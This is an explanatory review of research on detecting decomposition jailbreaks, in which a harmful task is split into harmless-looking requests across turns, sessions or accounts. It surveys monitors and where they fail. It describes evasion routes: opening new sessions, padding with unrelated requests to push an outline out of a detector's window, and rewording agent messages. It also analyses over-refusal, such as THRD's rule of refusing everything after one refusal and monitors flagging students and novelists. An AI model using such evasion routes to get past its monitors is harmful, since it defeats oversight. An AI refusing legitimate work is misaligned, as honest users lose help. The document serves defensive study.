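The simplest design is a language model that rereads the user's messages whenever a new one arrives. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, this sequential monitor estimates the probability that the messages so far serve a harmful goal and stops the conversation once the probability crosses a threshold. Rereading takes more compute as the conversation grows. Over 30 messages of equal length, the monitor processes the equivalent of 465 messages, while a request-level filter processes 30.

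Chen's team also built DecomposedHarm, a human-checked dataset of harmful tasks split into requests that look harmless. The part about AI agents contains 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones with the same multi-step structure. Each harmful sequence has three to thirteen requests, with a label marking the one at which the goal becomes achievable. The team counted a flag as correct if it came at or before that request, so a monitor that flagged the first request got full credit. In tests of ten models, a small model given worked examples or told to reason step by step could beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost.

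Pramod and colleagues reran the monitor with nine versions of its instructions on two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The plainest version reached an AUC of 0.945 on Gemma and 0.966 on Qwen, where 1 is perfect separation, so the basic idea still works on these models.

The advice about instructions held up less well. With worked examples, the monitor gave the maximum score to between 10 and 31 per cent of harmless conversations on Gemma, so no threshold could keep false positives within 10 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning took 49 to 80 times as much output on Gemma and raised the AUC by at most 0.036, while on Qwen it slightly lowered the AUC.

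The sequential monitor is particularly weak against outlines because it reads only the user's messages, and the outline is in the model's answer. It might detect what a treasure-hunt player is doing from the pattern of questions, but it couldn't measure how specific the answers had become.

### Reading the draft answer

Shen and colleagues presented TurnGate in *One Turn Too Late* (2026). *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trained monitor that reads the model's draft answer as well as the conversation history, and blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm.

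In the treasure hunt, the decisive answer is the third feature if the player has time to dig in 16 places, and the fifth if the player can dig only once. A monitor that waits for the decisive answer avoids flagging users who stop earlier, but an attacker keeps all the earlier answers. Someone also has to decide which answer was decisive in each training conversation.

When the model is an agent, the monitor must hold back any actions in the draft as well as its text, because a single response can trigger something irreversible. Sheta and Masoudi cite this risk in explaining why their gradient detector does not use the model's answers.

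Results from Guida and colleagues' own system show why it is useful for a monitor to read draft answers, though they did not test TurnGate. In their system, a separate model checks what the request would actually accomplish, whether the user is claiming special authority, whether the conversation is escalating or splitting up a harmful task, and whether the draft answer is harmful. Any one of these four checks can block the conversation.

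In a test of 50 decomposition attacks, 30 per cent succeeded without protection and 2 per cent succeeded with all four checks. The system blocked 39 of the 50 conversations. In 21 of those, only the check on the draft answer detected the attack, while the check on the conversation's direction caught 14 and the check on the request caught four. Without the check on draft answers, the success rate rose to 16 per cent.

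### Combining the current request with the past

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine several judgments into one score. A language model rates the current request from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation up to the previous turn shows malicious intent and, in some cases, whether the previous answer might help someone do harm. The score for turn *i* is

*F<sub>i</sub>* = *R<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − (*R<sub>i</sub>* − 1)/4) × *H*<sub>*i*−1</sub>,

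where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the rating of the current request and *H*<sub>*i*−1</sub> combines the two judgments about the past:

*H* = √(*αh*² + *βr*²).

Here *h* stands for the judgment on the history and *r* for the judgment on the previous answer. Each is zero if the judgment was favourable and a fixed penalty otherwise. The weights are *α* and *β*.

Suppose *H* is 2. A request rated 1 then scores 3, a request rated 3 scores 4, and a request rated 5 scores 5. The history counts fully when the current request looks harmless, and counts less as the request gets worse, until it adds nothing to a request that is bad enough by itself. This suits taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreaks, in which each request is mild but the history is suspicious.

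THRD adds a further penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three turns. As written, this rule covers level scores as well as rising ones, so it would apply to a steady series of expansions but also to a harmless conversation that stays at the lowest score throughout. THRD answers normally if the final score is low, adds safety constraints to the answer if it is moderate, and refuses if it is high. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

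THRD assesses each answer only after sending it, so it can't act on the assessment until the next turn. If the third feature in the treasure hunt made the conversation suspicious, THRD could not respond until the fourth request, with 16 places left. Ma and colleagues accept the delay because a single partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation, and because checking every draft would use more resources. That reasoning is weaker for the last entry of an outline, because the answer that makes the conversation suspicious may also complete the set.

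THRD cut the success rates of two automated multi-turn attacks on two small open models from 73–100 per cent to 0.2–4 per cent. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4 and 18.8 per cent. Those prompts were single messages, so these rates don't measure how often a longer harmless conversation would end in permanent refusal.

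Guida and colleagues obtained a much weaker result with a monitor in the style of THRD. It lowered the success rate of their 50 decomposition attacks only from 30 to 20 per cent, no better than the best of three guard models that judged messages separately. This is poor evidence about THRD itself, because their version did not judge answers and made earlier risks fade with time. In THRD's published formula, the weight given to earlier risks depends on how severe the current request is. They also chose the settings by hand and describe the comparison as a lower bound.

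Their own system also had an advantage because they developed its instructions on examples from the same attack sets. On conversations not used for this, 4 per cent of the decomposition attacks succeeded. Each figure also comes from a small sample. With one guard model, 36 per cent of attacks succeeded, more than with no protection at all, probably by chance.

### Handling long conversations

Rereading a long conversation takes a lot of compute, partly because of attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate each token to the others. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the conversation's length. Twenty-four messages of 256 tokens contain 6,144 tokens, which form about 37.7 million pairs in each layer of the model.

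*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation with a two-level detector. The lower level encodes each message separately, which takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million pairs. The upper level compares summaries of the messages and can use individual words where a summary isn't enough. The detector outputs a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and the operator sets the threshold. Because each message's encoding doesn't depend on the others, an operator could store the encodings and encode only each new message.

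The detector reads at most 256 tokens of each message and only the 24 most recent messages, counting the user's and the model's separately. If a conversation starts with an outline and then covers one entry per turn, the outline is no longer among those 24 messages when the user asks for the thirteenth entry. The most specific details in a long answer can also come after the 256-token cut-off.

The researchers, from the security company Zscaler, tested the detector on 14,038 conversations. It found 92.1 per cent of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8 per cent of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative they tried, found 78.3 per cent and flagged 5.8 per cent. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on nearly 100,000 conversations with similar kinds of attack, while Claude is a general-purpose model.

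The 92.1 per cent figure is also weak evidence about decomposition. Only 94 of the 5,856 jailbreaks came from the source that breaks harmful intent into fragments, so missing all of them would have lowered recall by only 1.6 points. Many of the others moved gradually towards harmful content or ended with one openly adversarial message.

### The harm window

All these results concern whether a monitor flags a conversation, but when it does so also matters to an operator who wants to intervene. To study timing, Pramod and colleagues turned the DecomposedHarm sequences into full transcripts, called traces, in which an AI agent carries out the requests. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of its tools. The main decomposition part of their October 2026 benchmark has 1,165 traces, 582 of them harmful. They tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were language models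 given instructions and three were based on guard models.

Pramod and colleagues locate harm in what the agent does, because the agent is what finally carries out the user's goal. They mark three points in each harmful trace:

- the evidence onset, *E*, is the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action;
- the goal onset, *O*, is the first message in which the agent commits to the user's harmful goal;
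- the execution onset, *O*<sub>exec</sub>, is the first use of a tool at or after *O*.

The harm window runs from *E* to *O*<sub>exec</sub>. The first flag is early if it comes before the window, timely if it falls within it, and late if it comes after.

Suppose the treasure-hunt assistant is an agent that can open files and send out a digging robot. The rules forbid it from opening the organisers' private notes or digging up the prize.

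| Message | What happens | Place in the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The player asks about the island, and the agent looks at public maps | Before the window |
| 8 | The agent says it will open the private notes | *E*, where the window opens |
| 9–11 | The agent opens the notes and reports what they contain | Inside |
| 12 | The agent says it will send the robot to the prize | *O* |
| 13 | The agent sends the robot | *O*<sub>exec</sub>, where the window closes |
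| 14 | The agent reports that the robot has the prize | After the window |

A first flag on message 5 would stop a player who had only looked at maps. A first flag on message 8 would protect both the notes and the prize. One on message 12 could still protect the prize, but by message 14 it would be too late.

In the benchmark, the median window was 10 messages long. Claude Opus 5 chose the evidence onsets. When a model from another developer independently labelled 40 of the traces, it picked the same message in 27, so some first flags may count as early or late only because of where Claude Opus 5 placed the onset.

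The window is harder to apply to a chat model that only writes text. If each entry of an outline is permitted and only the full collection is forbidden, the harm doesn't start at any one early answer, and the operator has to decide how much accumulated detail is too much. The benchmark is therefore more direct evidence about agents than about chat models.

### Good detection and poor timing

The table gives results for five of the configurations with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The thresholds allow the monitor to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless traces. The harmful traces include a second set with unrelated requests mixed in.

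| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The user's messages and tool results | The user's overall intent | 0.95 | 94% | 14% |
| The whole conversation | Its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
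| Quotations picked from the conversation | The agent's suspiciousness | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

An AUC of 0.95 means that, given a random harmful trace and a random harmless one, the monitor scored the harmful trace higher about 19 times in 20. Even the monitor that read one agent message at a time reached 0.90. Request-level filters can fail where this monitor succeeds because an agent's action can reveal a purpose that the user's request conceals. Reading the history raised recall from 78 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent.

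Timing was much worse. The monitor that judged the conversation's overall intent caught 96 per cent of the harmful traces, but its first flag fell inside the harm window in only 17 per cent. Nearly all the badly timed flags came early, partly because the monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent committed to it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's share of timely flags rose to 41 per cent.

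The timing figures in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. When they set the threshold in advance using separate harmless traces, the monitor that judged the agent's latest action raised its first flag within the window in 21 per cent of traces, and the monitor that judged overall intent did so in only 4 per cent.

An early flag isn't always a mistake. The researchers examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as writing a draft or searching for information, which the labels deliberately exclude from the window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the labels were late, and only one had no harmful content before it. An operator who sends flagged conversations to a reviewer may welcome a warning during preparation, but one who blocks automatically would stop people for steps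 that many honest users also take.

The monitors also flagged harm that never happened. The researchers cut off harmful traces at the evidence onset and added a message in which the agent refused to go on. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these traces on most models, always because of something before the refusal. Monitors that judged overall intent flagged more than 80 per cent on nearly every model and usually gave the refusal itself a high score, apparently because they treated a refusal that named the suspected harm as confirmation of it. In a deployed service, such flags would take up reviewers' time even though the model had already refused.

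All the traces are synthetic, and Gemma's prompt included the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's messages, which could have made harmful traces easier to recognise. When the researchers had Gemma rewrite 50 traces without the goal, the results for the monitor they tested barely changed. Including the goal is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, but the traces could still contain other artefacts of the model that generated them.

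### Harmless requests in between

An attacker can try to hide a decomposition by mixing in unrelated requests. Chen's team found in 2025 that this made harmful sequences harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues tested the same idea by inserting a harmless request between each pair of consecutive harmful ones with a probability of 50 per cent.

The effect was small. On Gemma, recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points depending on the monitor, and the AUC changed by at most 0.012. The share of timely flags fell by up to 5 points for some monitors and rose by up to 3 for others. The comparison may understate the damage because the mixed traces averaged 42 messages, compared with 28 for the harmless traces, and a monitor that scores more messages has more chances to flag something.

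How a monitor combines evidence affects how well it handles such mixing. Suppose five requests each score 6 out of 10 for suspicion. Adding fifteen harmless requests that each score 1 lowers the average to 2.25, but the highest score is still 6. The total in the treasure hunt also stays at 10 bits, however many questions about the weather come in between. When Hu and colleagues replaced the upper level of their detector with a plain average of the message summaries, recall fell from 92.1 to 75.6 per cent and false positives rose from 2.8 to 4.6 per cent.

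Mixing in unrelated exchanges also fills a detector's limited memory faster. If the detector reads only the last 24 messages, one unrelated exchange between entries would push the outline out of range at the seventh entry instead of the thirteenth.

None of this shows how well the monitors would work against an attacker who studies them and adapts. Guida and colleagues wrote 20 attacks aimed at weak points in their own system, which stopped 18. The two that got through were both decompositions. Pramod and colleagues had a model reword the agent's messages in traces that a monitor had caught, while keeping the user's requests and the agent's actions the same. At most two of 40 decomposition traces then escaped detection. A real attacker could also change the requests and actions, or continue in a new session that the monitor can't link to the old one.

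### False alarms at realistic rates

A false positive rate that looks low in a test can still produce a great many false alarms, because a service has far more harmless conversations than attacks. Take a million conversations that include 100 attacks, a made-up rate, and a monitor with 85 per cent recall and a 3 per cent false positive rate:

- true flags: 0.85 × 100 = 85;
- false flags: 0.03 × 999,900 = 29,997.

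Of the 30,082 flagged conversations, about one in 354 is an attack. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,500 hours.

The general formula for the share of flags that are true is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *p* is the share of conversations that are attacks. When attacks are this rare, recall has little influence on the result. A monitor that caught all 100 attacks would still have only one true flag in 301. To make half of its flags true at 85 per cent recall, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.0085 per cent.

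The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are in the conversations it reads. Hu and colleagues tested their detector on a set in which 42 per cent of the conversations were jailbreaks, and 95.9 per cent of its flags were correct. With the same recall and false positive rate but only 100 attacks per million conversations, about one flag in 305 would be correct. This is why Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false positive rate and avoid measures that depend on how common attacks are in the test.

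Their limit of 10 per cent is far too loose for automatic blocking, since it would allow about 100,000 false alarms in the example. They chose it as the strictest common limit that most of their monitors could meet. At 2 per cent, five of six combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold with Gemma, because too many harmless traces received the highest score.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.0085 per cent, a tester would need to run about 35,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. The benchmark has 583 harmless decomposition traces, and Hu and colleagues had 8,182 harmless conversations.

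A second check by a slower model can reduce false alarms. If it keeps 90 per cent of the attacks among the 30,082 flagged conversations and clears 99 per cent of the rest, about 76 attacks and 300 false alarms remain, so about one in five of these flags is correct. But this assumes that the second model is just as accurate on the conversations that the first one wrongly flagged, which are likely to be the hardest cases.

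### Honest work that goes from outline to detail

False alarms will probably be most common among users who work from outline to detail on a sensitive subject, such as a student revising toxicology topic by topic, a crime novelist asking about each stage of a forensic investigation, or a researcher going through each branch of the literature on a pathogen.

None of the results above includes a separate false positive rate for such users. Guida and colleagues measured wrongful refusals only on single prompts and say that the effect on harmless multi-turn conversations is unknown. The DecomposedHarm results are somewhat reassuring, because the better monitors could distinguish harmless sequences from harmful ones with the same multi-step structure. But those harmless sequences are ordinary tasks, and a toxicology student's questions are harder to distinguish from harmful ones.

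The harmless conversations that Hu and colleagues used include 666 that a language model wrote to resemble attacks in structure or to be unusually long. The overall false positive rate of 2.8 per cent amounts to about 230 false alarms. If all of them fell on those 666 conversations, the rate for that group would be about 35 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, but one that high would be consistent with the overall rate.

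A simpler version of their detector, which compared the message summaries but couldn't look back at individual words, had a false positive rate of 5.1 per cent. The researchers report that it flagged harmless instructional conversations because of their structure. Restoring access to the words lowered the rate to 2.8 per cent, which suggests that a monitor needs to examine what the entries contain as well as how the conversation develops.

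The training data could also teach a detector to treat an academic or fictional setting as a warning sign, which would make it more likely to flag real researchers and novelists. About half of the jailbreaks that Hu and colleagues used for training disguise a harmful request, for example by posing as a journalist, citing academic research or inventing a story. Most of the harmless look-alikes imitate the structure of attacks rather than these disguises. The published results don't show whether the detector learned to do this.

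Guida and colleagues handle such claims more carefully. Their system treats an unproven but ordinary claim about someone's job as plausible, so it doesn't block a conversation for the claim alone. Neither the claim nor a fictional setting makes an otherwise harmful answer acceptable, because the system judges an answer by what it would let someone do. In a small test, the system blocked none of ten harmless messages that mentioned a role. This leniency also lets some false credentials past this check, so the other checks have to catch any harmful content that follows.

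The harm a false alarm does to these users depends on how the operator responds. A reviewer may clear the toxicology student's conversation without the student noticing, but will have read a private conversation. An automatic block interrupts the work, and a rule like THRD's, under which the system refuses everything after the first refusal, ends the session. Ma and colleagues chose that rule for settings where missing an attack is worse than stopping a harmless user. A general chat service would do better to apply the rule only when a second check has confirmed the flag.

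## Detection across sessions and accounts

A conversation monitor adds up evidence within one session, so a user who asks for each entry of an outline in a new session restarts the count. To recover the evidence, a provider has to keep some record of earlier sessions and group related ones by user or by topic. Both methods catch attacks that a single-session check misses, but grouping by user depends on recognising the same user, and grouping by topic can link unrelated people who share an interest.

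The treasure-hunt monitor described earlier sends a session to a reviewer at 4 bits and blocks it at 6. If a player opens five sessions and asks about one feature in each, every session reaches only 2 bits, so the monitor doesn't send any of them to a reviewer or block them, but the player still collects all 10 bits. Each question has to name its feature because a new session has no earlier list to refer to, but the organisers allow questions about a single feature.

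Splitting a task this way also gets past models' own refusals more often. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two forbidden tasks in 1,080 runs. On average, 18.7 per cent of attempts succeeded when one message held all the parts, 26 per cent when the parts came one by one in a single session, and 37.4 per cent when each part had its own session. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

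### Adding up what one user has received

Isak and Dressman's detector, also called Magnet, starts from a list that experts write in advance of the components each kind of attack needs. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they supplied. The detector then merges the marks from all of a user's sessions:

*V* = *v*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *v*<sub>2</sub> ∨ … ∨ *v<sub>m</sub>*,

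where *v<sub>j</sub>* is a row of ones and zeros for session *j* and ∨ means that a component counts as received if any session supplied it. The detector flags the user once *V* covers a chosen share of the components for any attack on the list.

For the treasure hunt, the list contains the five features. A session about the quarter of the island gives 10000, one about the terrain gives 01000, and together they give 11000. A second session about the terrain changes nothing, and neither does one about the weather. If the organisers set the limit at three of the five features, the session that adds the third feature triggers the flag.

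In a test on 336 user histories, a detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for Magnet. A third detector, which picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history and judged them together, reached 72.0 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from linking the sessions rather than from the way Magnet counts. If about half of the histories were attacks, the 3-point difference between Magnet and the third detector amounts to roughly five attacks. About 95 per cent of Magnet's flags were correct, but that figure would be far lower in real traffic, where attacks are rare.

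Keeping a record for each user is a slightly older idea. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them as a group. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller guard model trained on such attacks, it rose from 0.76 to only 0.79, so the record seems to help most when the judge is a capable model.

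Both systems assume that the provider can trace all the requests to one user. Magnet also recognises only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components.

### Grouping transcripts by content

A provider that can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person can still notice that they are working on related things. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a case from 2025 in which attackers divided operations against thirty targets into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic identified the misuse later by combining evidence from separate sessions. The researchers' monitor, published in May 2026, tries to do this while the attack is still going on. It handles each new request as follows:

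1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that sees only the current session, gives the request and its context a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, *e*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system compares *e* with the centre *c<sub>j</sub>* of every existing cluster of transcripts and picks the closest, *j*\* = arg max<sub>*j*</sub> ⟨*e*, *c<sub>j</sub>*⟩. If even that one is too different, the system opens a new cluster. Otherwise it moves the centre slightly towards the new text.
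4. The cluster stores the transcript with its score, drops duplicates and ranks what remains by suspiciousness.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, a second language model reads the request beside the most suspicious transcripts in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored transcript. If 100,000 transcripts formed 500 clusters, the system would make 500 comparisons instead of 100,000.

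The system escalates to the second model when a new request scores high but not high enough for an outright refusal, or when the cluster contains several moderately suspicious transcripts, none of which would justify action alone. In the second case, the sum of the cluster's highest scores must pass a threshold, and several earlier transcripts must each exceed a minimum score.

Suppose the treasure-hunt organisers add the three highest scores, set the threshold at 1, and require each of the three to be at least 0.3. A single session scoring 0.4 would not trigger the second model. Three such sessions total 1.2, so the second model would review them together, even if they came from three accounts. Brown and colleagues instruct that model to give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one. They also tell it not to refuse merely because a request mentions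 software vulnerabilities or their repair.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the system on 50 attack campaigns, in which one language model divided hacking exercises among several agents that each saw only a part. They hid the campaigns among public transcripts of agents doing ordinary coding and web tasks, so both the attacks and the ordinary traffic were simulated. The standard monitor used for comparison ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini.

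A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and any refusal in a harmless conversation counted as a false positive.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
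| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the practical gain most clearly. With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, the stateful monitor would interrupt about 1,170 harmless conversations to catch 85 per cent of the campaigns, while the standard monitor would interrupt about 2,450. Linking cuts these interruptions by about half, but the stateful monitor would still interrupt more than four harmless conversations for every attack conversation in the traffic.

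Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The rows above can't confirm this because their false positive rates differ. The narrowing matters for deployment because a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

They also measured time to detection, the number of harmful turns before the monitor refuses one. With a hundredfold background, the stateful monitor took 25.4 turns at 85.0 per cent recall, and a standard monitor took 37.2 at 68.3 per cent. Both figures come from the slow end of the range, apparently the 99th percentile, and count a missed campaign at its full length. Since both monitors missed well over one campaign in a hundred, the difference probably comes more from the stateful monitor missing fewer long campaigns than from it catching the same campaigns sooner.

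The extra delay was negligible for about 99 per cent of requests, because the second model rarely runs.

Six testers with full knowledge of the system then attacked it for two months under 1,159 user IDs. They found that ambiguous transcripts stayed in a cluster's memory too long and raised false alarms, and that the system sometimes split one campaign across neighbouring clusters. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for a working jailbreak tend to reuse variants of the same one across sessions.

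These results are good evidence that linked transcripts help under equal conditions, but they don't predict how a deployed service would perform. The researchers treated all the hacking exercises as forbidden, which a real provider might not do, and they give no separate false positive rate for legitimate security work. Their definition of recall is also generous when a user fills in an outline entry by entry, because refusing only the last entry would count as a catch.

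### Requests that look related

Clustering works when the parts of a task resemble one another. The entries of a good outline overlap little, so clustering may not group the requests for them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* trains a small model to retrieve earlier requests that serve the same goal, even when the wording and topic differ. A guard model then judges the new request together with the retrieved ones. With one guard model, recall on harmful tasks rose from 52 to 74 per cent when it received five related requests instead of one, while precision stayed at about 91 per cent.

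Retrieval became less reliable when other people's requests looked similar. Among 50,000 real user queries, the closest match to a test request came from the same task 95.7 per cent of the time. Adding requests from other tasks on similar subjects lowered this to 77.2 per cent. For the parts of harmful tasks, it was between 51 and 62 per cent across five retrieval models. On a sensitive subject, the closest earlier request would therefore often have come from someone with a different purpose.

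Suppose many curious players in the treasure hunt each ask about one randomly chosen feature, and the monitor keeps a single running total for the whole subject. The chance that the first ten requests cover at least three different features is 99.9 per cent. A limit of 6 bits would therefore almost certainly block the subject within ten requests, although no player had more than 2 bits. A language model that reads the requests can't reliably correct this mistake, because ten curious players and one methodical player can send the same sentences.

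In August 2026, Sun and colleagues found that stateful defences depend on the provider being able to link the requests whose answers one attacker will combine.

### Account enforcement and vetted access

Providers already look for links between accounts when they investigate misuse. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 threat report that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", as Gizmodo reported. According to Dataconomy, the report described more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted. Investigators can therefore find coordinated misuse, but we can't tell from this figure what share of it they find.

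The provider can close the accounts involved and any others it can connect to the same people. This makes it harder for them to start again, but they keep the answers they have already received.

To connect accounts, Isak and Dressman suggest investigating payment details, device characteristics, login tokens and IP addresses, which they expect to be harder to vary across accounts than user IDs. They haven't tested any of these. Each can also link accounts that belong to different people, since a university may put thousands of students behind one IP address and a family may share a payment card.

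An identity check at registration would link accounts more reliably. It would also attach a person's legal name to every question they ask about an illness, a lawsuit or a poison. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger identity and authorisation checks reduce access and privacy.

With vetted access, everyone can use the service, but the provider gives the most sensitive details only to people who have shown that they need them. Protecting those details then no longer depends on linking sessions. If the treasure-hunt organisers give the last two features only to verified maintenance staff, ordinary players cannot narrow the search below 16 places, however many sessions they use.

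The burden of vetting falls on people who have good reasons but no institution behind them, such as independent researchers, students and novelists. A vetted account also becomes worth stealing. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, and this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Vetting therefore reduces the need for cross-session monitoring but doesn't remove it.

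Developers have some freedom to choose among these measures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying models that reach its "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and an internal group recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI already vets business customers for a different privilege, which is keeping their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Customers it approves become responsible for making sure that their own users follow its policies.

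### What providers keep, and who can read it

All cross-session monitoring needs stored data, so it conflicts with zero data retention. Under that arrangement, which banks, hospitals and law firms often require, the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their rules to deal with the conflict.

Anthropic was the first to require business customers who previously had zero retention to let it keep 30 days of prompts and answers if they want to use its most capable models. The rule is set out in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and took effect on 9 June 2026. The stated reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they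 can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already retained those conversations.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and can act on this information.

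In early September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic had followed with a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after businesses objected that the retention rule made its best models hard to use with sensitive information. The table compares the main arrangements for business customers.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can review flagged content |
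|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | No one at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
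| OpenAI: Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI uses the last arrangement only for specific customers, and only when it reasonably needs the data to investigate or prevent severe risks. It notifies those customers in writing.

Anthropic planned to phase in its new system starting later in the autumn, and until then it let eligible customers use two of its models with zero data retention. In the same announcement, Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. By that reasoning, its protection against misuse spread across sessions is weaker for those customers until the new system arrives.

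Customer review of the flags works well when an outsider has stolen a login or an employee is misusing one, because the customer wants to stop both. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI still learns that something is wrong and how serious it is, whereas Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer. Neither announcement explains whether the automated systems can compare activity between customers, which they would need to do to find a campaign spread across several customers.

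### Users grouped with strangers

A single-session monitor can make mistakes, but it bases them only on the user's own words, whereas a monitor that groups queries by content can refuse a toxicology student's question partly because of what strangers asked. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* warns that its method may block harmless users when it combines unrelated earlier queries so that they appear to serve a harmful purpose. The paper lists consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before using the method, and presents it as a way to sort cases for attention, not as a complete defence.

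A wrong grouping also exposes other people's conversations, because a reviewer checking the student's case may have to read the other transcripts in the cluster, most of which may come from people who did nothing wrong either. The student also has little evidence to support an appeal. Under Private Safety Processing, customers can investigate an alert with the information in their own systems and choose what to share with OpenAI. That works if the alert is based on the customer's own traffic, but not if it is based on a resemblance to other accounts, because the decisive evidence is then in conversations that the provider can't show them without breaching someone else's privacy.

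Technology can limit who reads the data more reliably than a written policy. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that encryption and secure hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals as an open problem. Encryption prevents staff from browsing the student's questions, but the grouping can still be wrong.

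The response should therefore depend on how the sessions or accounts are linked. Similar content is enough reason to have a second model or a reviewer look more closely, or to withhold one sensitive answer. Closing an account is much harder to justify without evidence, from the account itself or from a reliable link to another account, that the same user collected the pieces.

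## Limiting the detail of answers

A provider can limit how much its model discloses even when it can't tell which sessions belong together or what a user wants. It can judge each answer by the usable detail it adds and withhold whatever would make harm easier. In OpenAI's tests, a model trained this way was more helpful than one trained to refuse, and at least as safe on most kinds of request. It is much less certain that such a limit holds over a series of follow-up questions, and the closest test, in medicine, had poor results.

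### Why a limit on detail suits outlines

A model trained to refuse has to infer intent from the request, and the wording can mislead it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that the company's o3 model answered one technical request in full but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. A limit on detail would treat the two requests alike, because the answers would be equally useful to someone planning harm.

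Under a rule that allows general answers but not specific ones, an assistant would provide an outline and withhold details once the entries reached restricted content. The treasure-hunt assistant could list the five features and describe the island's terrain in general, but it couldn't describe the terrain around the prize. It wouldn't have to judge whether the player was curious or methodical.

The rule is simple to apply when a single answer crosses the limit. When answers are restricted only in combination, the assistant again needs a record of what it has already disclosed.

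### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5. In the first stage, a reasoning model reads a prompt together with the safety policy for that subject and drafts an answer. A second model removes unsafe drafts, and the model in training learns from the rest without seeing the policy. It learns to choose among a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

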